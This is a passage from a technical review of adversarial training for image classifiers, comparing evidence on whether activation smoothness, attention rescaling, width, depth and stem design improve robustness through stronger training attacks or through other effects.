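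In Wong and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, going from one attack step to seven added 4.6 points of robust accuracy. If the GELU version of ResNet-50 gained as much on ImageNet, its robust accuracy would rise from 35.5% to about 40%, still below the 41.8% that XCiT-S12 reached with a single step. The real gain could well be smaller, since the perturbation budget on ImageNet is only half as large and extra steps usually matter less at small budgets. It could also be larger, because ImageNet pictures have many more pixels for the attacker to change.

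## Experiments that improve the attacker's gradients

An attacker can strengthen a one-step attack without adding steps by following a better gradient. If the attack-strength explanation is right, models that train against such an attack should become more robust. Researchers have tested this by smoothing the activation function in ResNets and by rescaling the attention scores in vision transformers. Both changes raised robustness, but they can help the learner as well as the attacker.

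### How ReLU can mislead an attack

ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope. A unit whose input lies just below zero therefore contributes nothing to the attacker's gradient, even if a small change to the image would make that input positive.

In 2020, Xie and colleagues argued that this abrupt change weakens adversarial training. They replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation called Parametric Softplus:

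$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

They set α to 10, which keeps the curve close to ReLU but lets the slope rise gradually from 0 to 1. At an input of −0.1, the slope is 0.27, while ReLU's is 0.

An example with a single pixel shows why this can help an attacker. Let *a* be the change to the pixel, limited to between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

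$$L = -0.1a + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.1)$$

At the clean image, where *a* = 0, the ReLU unit is off and the gradient is −0.1. FGSM therefore lowers the pixel to −1 and reaches a loss of 0.1, although the maximum is 0.8, at *a* = 1. More PGD steps from the clean image would not help, because the slope stays at −0.1 all the way to *a* = −1. If the backward pass uses the slope of Parametric Softplus, the gradient is −0.1 + 0.27 = 0.17, so FGSM raises the pixel and reaches the maximum. The smoothed gradient is inaccurate at the clean image, but it gives a better direction for a large step.

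### Changing only the backward pass

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, using PGD-1 with a budget and a step size of 4/255. They kept ReLU in every forward pass and changed only the slope used in the backward pass. They made this change for the attacker, for the learner, or for both, and tested the finished models with PGD-200:

| Slope used by the attacker | Slope used by the learner | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
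|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% | – |
| Parametric Softplus | ReLU | 68.3% | 34.5% | +1.5 points |
| ReLU | Parametric Softplus | 69.4% | 35.8% | +2.8 points |
| Parametric Softplus | Parametric Softplus | 68.9% | 36.9% | +3.9 points |

Changing the slope for the attacker alone is one of the most direct tests of the attack-strength explanation. Robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points even though the architecture, the number of attack steps and the rule for updating the weights stayed the same. Clean accuracy fell by half a point, as it often does when training examples become harder.

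Xie and colleagues tested whether the smoothed gradient made the attack stronger by running PGD-1 with and without it against fully trained networks. Smoothing lowered the accuracy under attack of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from 16.9% to 12.9%, but that of an adversarially trained one only from 48.7% to 48.0%. The second network was probably the ReLU baseline, whose accuracy fell to 33.0% under PGD-200. If so, the smoothed gradient closed less than a twentieth of the gap between PGD-1 and PGD-200. It may have helped more early in training, when the network still resembled an ordinarily trained one.

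Adding a second attack step improved robustness less than smoothing the gradient did. With ReLU in both passes, training with PGD-2 raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the smoothed gradient, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1. This fits poorly with the attack-strength explanation, because one would expect a second step to close more of a 15.7-point gap than the smoothed gradient did. However, Xie and colleagues did not give the step size for PGD-2, and short steps would have made the attack weaker. They also reported no repeated runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

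The smoothed slope helped more in the weight updates than in the attack. Using it only in the weight updates raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.6, and lowered the average training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. A stronger attack would tend to raise the training loss, so the fall suggests that the network learned better from its examples. Training for twice as many epochs also lowered the loss, to 2.62, and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but it reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

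### The attacker's share of the gain

The attacker's 1.5 points are 38% of the combined gain of 3.9 points, but this share depends on the order of the changes. If the learner already uses the smoothed slope, changing the attacker's slope adds only 1.1 points, or 28% of the total. The two separate gains add up to 4.3 points, more than the combined gain, so they partly overlap.

Even a range of 28% to 38% assumes that the learner's gradient does not affect the attack. But better weight updates might also produce a loss surface on which one-step attacks work better, as the light recipe seems to have done for XCiT-S12. Part of the learner's 2.8 points would then come from attack strength. To check this, Xie and colleagues would have had to measure how close PGD-1 came to a long attack on each of the four networks during training.

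Replacing ReLU in the forward pass too produced larger gains. A ResNet-50 with Parametric Softplus in both passes reached 38.7%. The best activation function was SiLU, which multiplies its input by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The model with SiLU reached 42.3%, a gain of 9.3 points, with a clean accuracy of 69.7%.

The attacker's 1.5 points are only 16% of that gain, but this figure is an even rougher estimate. The 1.5 points come from a ReLU network in which the attacker used the slope of a different function, whereas in a SiLU network the attacker follows the exact gradient of a smoother loss. The attack might therefore have improved more in the SiLU network. Changing the forward pass also changes what the network can learn, independently of the attack.

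A further experiment supports the claim that smoothness itself matters on ImageNet. Unlike ReLU, SiLU and Parametric Softplus also respond to negative inputs, which might have explained their advantage instead. Xie and colleagues therefore designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs, like ReLU, but bends gradually above zero. It still reached 40.3%.

Other experiments varied α in ELU, an activation function that levels off at −α for very negative inputs. ELU is smooth when α is 1, but when α is 2 its slope drops abruptly from 2 to 1 at zero. This kink lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. CELU, a variant that stays smooth for every α, lost only 0.5 points. These experiments changed the gradients for both the attacker and the learner, so they don't show which of them the kink harmed.

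The experiments show that a change to the architecture can improve robustness partly by strengthening the attack used in training, though they suggest that the stronger attack accounted for the smaller part of the gain. Smoothness cannot explain XCiT-S12's lead over a ResNet-50 that also uses GELU.

### Smaller and less consistent gains on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, smooth activation functions helped much less. Xie and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with PGD-1 at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Compared with ReLU, Softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU raised robust accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU clearly lowered it.

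Gowal and colleagues compared activation functions in a wide ResNet, also on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but with a ten-step training attack. The table shows the change in robust accuracy relative to ReLU in both studies:

| Activation function | One attack step (Xie and colleagues) | Ten steps (Gowal and colleagues) | Ten steps with extra images (Gowal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | +2.3 points | −0.2 points | −0.6 points |
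| GELU | +0.7 points | −0.1 points | +1.0 points |
| SiLU | worse than ReLU | +0.6 points | +1.1 points |
| ELU | worse than ReLU | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Leaky ReLU (not smooth) | – | +0.2 points | +0.1 points |

Some of the differences in the ten-step columns are no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the ReLU network. For the other activation functions, Gowal and colleagues trained two models and kept the one that did better on separate validation images, which slightly favours those functions. They report SiLU's gain without extra images as 0.8 points in the text, but their table implies 0.6.

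If smooth functions helped only by making weak attacks stronger, their advantage should disappear with ten attack steps. Softplus and GELU fit this pattern without extra images. SiLU showed the opposite pattern, hurting with one step and helping with ten. ELU hurt in both studies. The comparison is also imprecise because the studies used different networks and training schedules.

Xie and colleagues trained with one attack step on both datasets, so the number of steps does not explain why the gains were so much larger on ImageNet. The smallest gain there was 5.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the smallest gain among the functions that helped was 0.7 points, and SiLU, the best choice on ImageNet, was harmful. GELU improved the ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues by nine points on ImageNet under AutoAttack, so testing with AutoAttack instead of PGD-200 does not explain the difference either. The dataset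 is a more likely reason, but the network and the budget also changed.

Results from Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the budget may matter too. They trained a ResNet-50 with GELU on ImageNet at 8/255, using the setup of Bai and colleagues, and it reached 17.14% under AutoAttack. Another group's ResNet-50 with ReLU, trained for the same budget, reached 19.72%. When the budget limited the overall length of the perturbation, GELU led only slightly, 35.60% to 34.84%. The groups' training methods may differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the activation function. But Debenedetti and colleagues had first reproduced the results of Bai and colleagues at 4/255, which makes a simple mistake in their setup less likely.

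The dataset and attack strength are not strictly separate explanations, because the same single step can come closer to the worst case on one dataset than on another. But the training errors on CIFAR-10 suggest a cause other than attack strength. The error was 4.1 points higher with SiLU than with ReLU, and 10.6 points higher with ELU. Stronger attacks would also raise the training error, but they should have made the models more robust. The networks with SiLU and ELU probably learned less from their training examples.

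In later CIFAR-10 experiments, the effect of smooth activation functions also varied with the function and the training setup. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet with TRADES, which usually uses a ten-step attack. Replacing ReLU with Softplus raised robust accuracy from 48.96% to 50.35%, so a smooth function can still help when the training attack is not especially weak. In one comparison in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Softplus did much worse than ReLU under AutoAttack (41.4% compared with 48.5%), and SiLU did slightly better (49.0%). When training included synthetic images, SiLU was 2.5 points behind ReLU.

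### Curvature instead of smoothness

How sharply an activation function bends may matter more than whether it is smooth. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) measures this sharpness by the largest value of the function's second derivative. For Parametric Softplus, that value is α/4, so a larger α gives a sharper bend, while ReLU's bend is infinitely sharp.

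They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with three families of functions whose bends ranged from gentle to sharp. In all three, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. They found the same range for a wide ResNet, for two other methods of adversarial training and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

SiLU shows how much the bend can matter. Yu and colleagues used a version with an adjustable α:

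$$f(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

The largest second derivative of SiLU with parameter α is α/2. Ordinary SiLU, with α = 1, reached 48.08%, below ReLU's 51.37%. With α = 14, SiLU is much closer to ReLU but still smooth, and it reached 54.79%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the 6.7-point difference between the two SiLU results is too large to be chance alone.

This result is hard to explain by attack strength. The slope changes more slowly when the bend is gentler, so a single gradient should be a better guide to the loss nearby. Ordinary SiLU should then have produced the stronger training attack and the more robust model. Yu and colleagues instead point to two effects on the learner. They argue that gentle functions are too close to linear for the network to learn well, and that very sharp ones make the loss change abruptly with the weights, which harms generalization.

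Their explanation also has gaps. They measured the loss's sensitivity to the weights in networks trained without adversarial examples, and they did not measure the strength of the training attack. ELU doesn't fit the explanation either. Its largest second derivative is 1.0, closer to the best range than GELU's 0.798, but it had the lowest robust accuracy of all the functions, at 43.11%.

Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, had already found that gently bending activation functions reduce the gap in robust accuracy between training images and new ones. This held for both SiLU and Leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative input through and still has a kink at zero, so the benefit does not require smoothness. A smaller gap does not guarantee a more robust model, because a function can narrow the gap by making the model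 fit its training images less well.

Theory gives some support to the original concern about ReLU. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that change only a few pixels. It assumes a limit on how much the gradient can differ between two sets of weights. For a smooth network, this limit shrinks to zero as the weights get closer together, but for a ReLU network it shrinks only to a positive constant. The paper infers that non-smooth activation functions make the loss surface of adversarial training more rugged, but the assumed limit doesn't measure how rugged the surface is in practice.

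*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven activation functions in an adversarially trained 18-layer ResNet and found that ReLU worked best, but it measured robustness only with FGSM. If ReLU gives the attacker worse gradients, FGSM would overestimate the robustness of the ReLU network in particular, and a stronger attack might change the ranking.

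### How attention can hide the gradient

Vision transformers have a different weakness in their gradients. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of patches, and these scores determine how much information a patch takes from each of the others. The softmax function turns a patch's scores *z* into positive weights *p* that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentials quickly become too large for a computer to store, so all the main deep-learning frameworks first subtract the largest score from every score (*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, 2026). The largest exponential is then exactly 1, but the others can be so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which is called underflow. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), this happens when a score is below the largest by about 17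 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

Suppose a patch has two scores, 120 and 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights are exactly 1 and 0. The slope of each weight with respect to its own score is the product of the two weights, *p*₁*p*₂, which is also 0. The attacker's gradient therefore contains no information about how to redirect the patch's attention, although a large enough change to the image might redirect it. Dividing both scores by 100 gives 1.2 and 0. The weights become 0.77 and 0.23, with a product of 0.18, so the attacker can see how changing the scores would affect the weights.

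Even without underflow, the slope can be far too small to influence the attack. In the example, it would be about 10⁻⁵² with exact arithmetic. More precise arithmetic would therefore probably not help much, but smaller scores would. The attacker does not lose the whole gradient, however, because some of it bypasses the attention weights, for instance through the shortcuts around each layer.

Jain and Dutta measured the gap between the two highest attention scores in ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 12 attention blocks. In a version trained without adversarial examples, the gap reached about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the last. When the gap exceeds 103, every attention weight except the largest underflows to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. They did not show the same measurements for an adversarially trained network, which would have been more relevant to the training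 attack.

Networks without attention can have similar trouble because they usually apply a softmax to their final outputs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on a 20-layer ResNet that maximized the cross-entropy loss, which includes this softmax. One multi-step attack left the network with 16% accuracy even when allowed to change every pixel to any value, which should have reduced accuracy to zero. The paper attributes the failure to gradient masking. A vision transformer has the same final softmax and another one in every attention block.

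### Rescaling attention during an attack

Jain and Dutta first multiplied the scores in every attention block by the same factor. On an adversarially trained ViT-B16 for CIFAR-10, a factor of 0.01 lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 61.10% to 59.43%. A factor of 10 raised accuracy to 66.78%, as one would expect if large scores hide the gradient.

Their full method, adaptive attention scaling, finds a separate factor for each block. It takes ten gradient steps to find the factors that most change the network's internal features, and then runs an ordinary attack on the rescaled network. The method lowered accuracy under every attack they tried, and it helped FGSM the most:

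| Attention scores in ViT-B16 | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.48% | 63.14% | 61.10% |
| All multiplied by 0.01 | 63.78% | 60.64% | 59.43% |
| Adaptive scaling | 61.04% | 58.21% | 58.01% |

Adaptive scaling brought the one-step FGSM attack closer to the longer PGD-100, reducing the difference between them from 5.4 to 3.0 points. The attack-strength explanation is about this kind of change. Without rescaling, PGD did not catch up with the rescaled attacks even when it ran for 1,000 steps.

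The accuracies in the table are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because rescaling changes the network's function as well as its gradients, and Jain and Dutta seem to report the accuracy of the rescaled network. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as the original's (87.31% compared with 87.43%), but it could be a little less robust. Testing the same perturbed images on the original network would have distinguished a stronger attack from a weaker model.

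### Training with rescaled attention

The same method can strengthen the attack during training. Jain and Dutta ran ordinary adversarial training with ten attack steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but every few epochs they used adaptive scaling to find new factors and put them into the network. This added less than 1% to the computation.

| Model | Training | PGD-100 | PGD-100 with adaptive scaling | AutoAttack |
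|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 | Ordinary adversarial training | 59.12% | 54.24% | 53.14% |
| ViT-B16 | With adaptive scaling | 58.12% | 57.78% | 56.61% |
| XCiT-S12 | Ordinary adversarial training | 61.48% | 57.06% | 56.14% |
| XCiT-S12 | With adaptive scaling | 59.94% | 57.84% | 57.42% |

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 3.5 points for ViT-B16 and by 1.3 points for XCiT-S12. Accuracy under plain PGD-100 fell slightly for both, so PGD became a better guide to their true robustness. For ViT-B16, the difference between accuracy under PGD-100 and under AutoAttack shrank from 6.0 to 1.5 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method raised ViT-B16's accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.78% to 27.32%.

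These results fit the attack-strength explanation, but training with adaptive scaling changes more than the attack. The new factors stay in the network while the learner updates the weights, so smaller scores give the learner better gradients too. The scaling may also make the attention layers easier to train or help them generalize. When Xie and colleagues tested the two gradient effects separately for ReLU, improving the learner's gradients raised robustness almost twice as much as improving the attacker's. Jain and Dutta did not run a version in which only the attacker used the rescaled scores.

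The cause of the gain for XCiT-S12 is less certain. The original model's accuracies on unaltered images and under AutoAttack are identical to those Debenedetti and colleagues published for their own XCiT-S12, which they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Jain and Dutta report training their XCiT models for 300 epochs. If they took the baseline from the earlier paper, some of the 1.3-point gain could come from the difference in training length.

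One would expect a smaller gain given XCiT's design. In its main attention layers, XCiT scales vectors to unit length before comparing them, so each attention score is a number between −1 and 1 divided by a learned constant τ. Two scores can differ by at most 2/τ, so underflow can occur in 32-bit arithmetic only if τ is below about 0.02. Underflow could still occur in XCiT's two final layers, which gather information for the classification using ordinary attention without this limit.

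Jain and Dutta also suspect that vision transformers need special training recipes, such as high weight decay, because of hidden gradients. High weight decay keeps the weights small, which could keep the attention scores small and the attack effective. This might help explain why the light recipe improved DeiT-S, which uses ordinary attention. It is a less likely explanation for XCiT-S12, whose attention scores are limited, and it cannot apply to ConvNeXt.

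### What this means for PGD-200 as a reference

Debenedetti and colleagues evaluated few-step attacks on XCiT-S12 by comparing them with PGD-200, so their result depends on how well long PGD attacks work on this design. On CIFAR-10, the original XCiT-S12 had 61.48% accuracy under PGD-100 but only 56.14% under AutoAttack, so PGD-100 missed adversarial examples for at least 5.3% of the images. Another 100 steps would probably not have found many of them, since even 1,000 steps did not help enough on ViT-B16.

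Plain PGD probably fell short of the highest loss on some images, unless rescaling itself made the network less robust. PGD-100 with adaptive scaling lowered the accuracy to 57.06%, most of the way to AutoAttack's result. The adversarial examples that PGD missed don't prove this on their own, because some of the attacks in AutoAttack maximize other losses and can change a model's answer without reaching a higher cross-entropy. If plain PGD did fall short, a PGD-200 reference would be too low, and few-step attacks on XCiT-S12 would look more effective than they were.

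The CIFAR-10 result does not apply directly to the original measurements, which used ImageNet and half the perturbation budget. Debenedetti and colleagues also adapted the CIFAR-10 model to smaller images and fine-tuned it with a ten-step attack, whereas they trained the ImageNet model with a one-step attack. However, the ImageNet results show gaps of a similar size.

On ImageNet, XCiT-S12 trained with the light recipe had 6.9 points lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD-100. The difference was 5.9 points for Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with ReLU, and 4.8 points for both their DeiT-S and their ResNet-50 with GELU. The AutoAttack test of XCiT-S12 used only 5,000 of the 50,000 images in the PGD test, which adds an uncertainty of about 0.7 points.

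PGD leaves a sizeable gap on every design, so a large gap does not indicate a problem specific to XCiT. However, the gap is about two points wider for XCiT-S12 than for the ResNet-50 with GELU, which could mean that PGD-200 falls further short on XCiT. If so, part of XCiT's measured advantage in attack effectiveness might come from a weaker reference attack. The size of that part depends on how much loss PGD missed, which cannot be determined from accuracies alone.

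## Evidence that architecture also works in other ways

If architecture itself affects robustness, designs should still differ in robustness when they all train against attacks so strong that extra steps add little. Studies on CIFAR-10 come closest to testing this, because they usually train with about ten attack steps. On ImageNet, extra steps take so much compute that most comparisons use one to three.

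### Width and depth with a ten-step attack

Gowal and colleagues trained twelve wide ResNets, which are ResNets with more channels per layer, on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack at 8/255. They varied the number of layers and the factor by which they multiplied the usual number of channels. The table shows robust accuracy under their combination of strong attacks:

| Layers | 10 times the channels | 15 times | 20 times |
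|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% |

The largest network is 2.4 points more robust than the smallest. Training the smallest with 16 attack steps instead of ten added just 0.5 points. If it were behind only because ten steps worked less well on it, the extra steps should have recovered much of the difference. With 500,000 extra images, the largest network leads by 2.7 points, and 16 steps again add 0.5 points to the smallest. Capacity therefore seems to help in a way that a stronger attack does not.

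However, a larger network is not always more robust. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) also trained with ten steps on CIFAR-10. They started from a 34-layer wide ResNet, which processes an image in three stages of five blocks each, and trained all 125 versions with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage. The original ranked 45th. The best version, with nine, seven and one blocks, had less than half as many parameters as the original but reached 54.03% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with the original's 51.43%. Among versions with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy differed by up to six points.

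Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width worked about as well, giving 54.28%. The original network reached 52.04% in that experiment, so two runs of the same design can differ by at least 0.6 points.

Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled up the version with the narrow last stage and compared it with a standard wide ResNet with about the same number of parameters. With ordinary adversarial training, the redesigned network led by 2.3 points under PGD-20 but only 0.9 points under AutoAttack, a stronger test. With TRADES, its lead under AutoAttack was 1.6 points. Although the parameter counts are similar, the redesigned network needs about twice as much computation per image (19.1 billion operations compared with 9.6 billion).

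Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the benefit with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number *K* for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. A network with a small *K* cannot change its output much when the input changes a little. They found that shrinking the last stage lowered an estimate of *K*. This would be a route to robustness that does not go through the training attack, because *K* limits how steep the loss is, whereas the effectiveness of a one-step attack depends on how much the loss curves. But they estimated *K* from how far PGD-20 could move the network's outputs. That is close to measuring robustness itself, so the estimate describes the improvement more than it explains it.

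### Redesigned blocks at equal computation

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, made a broader search. They adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and combined the best choices into a family called RobustResNet. Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 used TRADES, which usually trains with ten attack steps, and averaged three runs of each network:

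| Billion operations per image | Wide ResNet (parameters) | AutoAttack | RobustResNet (parameters) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 5 | 36.5M | 51.66% | 19.2M | 54.42% |
| about 10 | 66.5M | 51.97% | 39.0M | 55.49% |
| about 20 | 128M | 52.63% | 75.9M | 55.84% |
| about 39 | 267M | 52.80% | 147M | 56.29% |

Making the wide ResNet seven times as large added 1.1 points. Changing its design while keeping the amount of computation the same added between 2.8 and 3.5 points, with little more than half the parameters. The redesigned blocks still use ReLU and batch normalization, so smoother activation functions cannot be the reason. Attack strength is also unlikely to explain much of the gain, because the smallest wide ResNet in this table gained only 0.5 points from 16 steps in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

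Much of the gain came from splitting the channels of each convolution into eight groups and processing the groups one after another, so that later groups could use the results of earlier ones. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' largest network, this raised accuracy under PGD-20 by about two points. But the benefit of the whole redesign depended on the training loss. According to the longer version of *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), the smallest RobustResNet led under PGD-20 by 5.2 points with ordinary adversarial training but by only 1.7 points with MART, a method that gives more weight to misclassified images.

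These CIFAR-10 studies are the best evidence for the architecture explanation, but nobody measured how close the ten-step attack came to the worst case on each design. More steps don't help an attack that follows misleading gradients, so a design with more reliable gradients could still have trained on somewhat harder examples.

### From one step to three on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, compared more than 150 designs. They used one-step training to choose between them because it was fast. They then changed ResNet-50 step by step, keeping the number of parameters at about 26 million:

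| Change to ResNet-50 | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.43% | – |
| More blocks in the first three stages, only one in the last | 33.33% | +2.90 points |
| Different channel widths and grouped convolutions | 33.94% | +0.61 points |
| Wider first layer and later downsampling | 34.86% | +0.92 points |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 36.61% | +1.75 points |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 39.48% | +2.87 points |
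| One normalization layer fewer per block | 39.88% | +0.40 points |

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks summarize each channel over the whole image and use the summaries to strengthen or weaken channels. The switch to SiLU could have strengthened the training attack, as the experiments on smooth activation functions suggest, but it accounts for less than a third of the total 9.5-point gain.

Peng and colleagues then trained the final design, RobArch-S, with a stronger attack, using the training settings of Salman and colleagues, who had published an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 2020. Singh and colleagues list three attack steps for both models. RobArch-S reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet-50 reached 34.96%, a gap of 9.2 points. If ResNet-50 had been behind mainly because training with a single attack step worked badly on it, two more steps should have narrowed the gap,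 but it hardly changed.

The comparison has some flaws. Peng and colleagues measured the first gap with PGD-10 and the second with AutoAttack, and the three-step training ran for many more epochs. RobArch-S needs 6.3 billion operations per image, while ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion. Its design also differs from those of XCiT and ConvNeXt, so its lead shows that architecture can matter a good deal on ImageNet but doesn't explain why those two models lead.

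The same ResNet-50 also provides some support for the attack-strength explanation. Salman and colleagues trained it with ReLU and three attack steps, and its 34.96% is 8.6 points higher than the 26.41% that Bai and colleagues got from a ReLU ResNet-50 trained with one step. Singh and colleagues measured the three-step model at 33.18%, which is still 6.8 points higher. Salman's and Bai's groups used different training settings, so the extra steps may explain only part of the difference. When Xie and colleagues changed only the number of steps, a second step added 0.6 points under PGD-200. The three-step ReLU ResNet-50 was still about seven to nine points behind XCiT-S12, which was trained with one step.

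Design rankings from one-step searches also partly reflect which designs keep the attack working rather than which designs are better, as the attack-strength explanation would predict. When Peng and colleagues replaced the 7×7 filters in ResNet-50's first layer with 3×3 or 5×5 filters, training suffered catastrophic overfitting and the models lost all their robustness. Very deep and narrow networks collapsed too.

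Results also carry over poorly between datasets. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that ordinary squeeze-and-excitation blocks slightly lowered robustness on CIFAR-10, although the same kind of block clearly helped on ImageNet. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, attribute the conflict to a setting that controls how strongly the block compresses its channel summaries. The narrow last stage that helped on CIFAR-10 raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-10 on ImageNet only from 30.48% to 31.14% with one-step training, according to an appendix of *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*.

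### The first layers of the network

The usual patch stem cuts the image into separate patches, whereas a convolutional stem has overlapping filters and reduces the resolution more gradually. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues gave ResNet-50 a stem of 4×4 patches and then gradually increased the overlap between them. With one-step training, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 31.68% without overlap to 33.20% with the most overlap.

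Singh and colleagues tested the stem with two-step training on three designs. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the same overall layout as the vision transformer ViT-S but uses convolutions instead of attention. ConvNeXt-T also uses convolutions, but it lowers the resolution in stages as a ResNet does. The table compares short training from random weights with Singh and colleagues' full recipe, which starts from clean pre-trained weights and uses heavy augmentation for 300 epochs:

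| Design | Random weights, patch stem | Random weights, convolutional stem | Full recipe, patch stem | Full recipe, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 37.6% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 33.5% | 44.2% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 34.4% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

With a patch stem, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S are almost equally robust under both recipes, so replacing attention with convolutions made little difference. ConvNeXt-T is more than four points ahead of both, which suggests that lowering the resolution in stages matters more than the choice between attention and convolution. ConvNeXt-T has about six million more parameters but needs about the same amount of computation. A convolutional stem closes most of the gap for ViT-S.

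A third attack step added 0.7 points to ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem and 0.1 points to the larger ConvNeXt-B, so two steps seem nearly enough for ConvNeXt under this recipe. Singh and colleagues did not try a third step on ViT-S, where it might have helped more, so the 4.6-point gap between ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S with patch stems could still be partly due to a weaker attack on the transformer.

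The stem had a much larger effect on robustness to attacks the models had never trained against. Singh and colleagues also tested attacks that limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Under the full recipe, ConvNeXt-T kept 38.0% accuracy against these attacks with a patch stem and 48.4% with a convolutional one. The two versions differed by only 0.9 points under the kind of attack used in training. A slightly stronger training attack seems unlikely to explain a ten-point difference on another kind of attack. The stem probably changed what the network learned from its adversarial examples.

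### Larger networks with a one-step attack

Xie and colleagues enlarged ResNet-50 in several ways and trained every version on ImageNet with a single attack step. They did this once with ReLU and once with SiLU, and tested with PGD-200:

| Network | With ReLU | With SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% |
| About three times as deep (ResNet-152) | 39.4% | 46.0% |
| Four times as wide | 36.7% | 45.1% |
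| Larger images (380 pixels wide instead of 224) | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| All three changes together | 46.3% | 51.2% |

With ReLU, tripling the depth added 6.4 points. This may be because ResNet-152 has more capacity to fit adversarial examples, as Mądry and colleagues had argued in 2017. But the deeper network could also have trained on harder examples, since Xie and colleagues did not measure how close the one-step attack came to the worst case on either network.

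Tripling the depth of the SiLU networks raised their clean accuracy by 4.2 points along with their robustness. This is some evidence for the role of capacity, because greater capacity would raise clean accuracy, while a stronger attack alone probably would not, since harder training examples tend to lower it. Gowal and colleagues' results with ten steps also favour capacity, because larger networks were more robust there too.

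Attack strength may still explain part of the gain from depth with ReLU. Depth added only 3.7 points with SiLU, which gives the attacker better gradients. If depth helped the ReLU network partly by making up for a weak attack, it should help less with SiLU, which already improves the attack. But the SiLU networks also started from a much higher level, so diminishing returns could produce the same pattern.

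One-step training can also hide the benefit of capacity, as it did for XCiT-L12 until Debenedetti and colleagues added a second attack step. If enlarging a network weakens the attack used to train it, the measured gain from scaling understates how much the extra capacity could help.

Xie and colleagues suggest that larger images let the attacker create stronger examples and also let the network learn better features. The first effect fits the attack-strength explanation and the second fits the architecture explanation, but the experiment does not separate them.

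### The gap between training images and new ones

A model's robust generalization gap is the difference between its robust accuracy on its training images and on new ones. As with robust overfitting, a stronger training attack doesn't necessarily close this gap.

Gowal and colleagues' experiments show how much room for improvement there is outside the attack. All the changes below apply to the same wide ResNet with 28 layers:

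| Change to training | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500,000 extra images | +7.6 points |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | +1.5 points |
| Removing weight decay | −5.1 points |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | +0.5 points |

The extra images helped about fifteen times as much as the extra steps, even though some of their labels were probably wrong. At ten steps on CIFAR-10, a lack of data limits robustness much more than a weak attack does.

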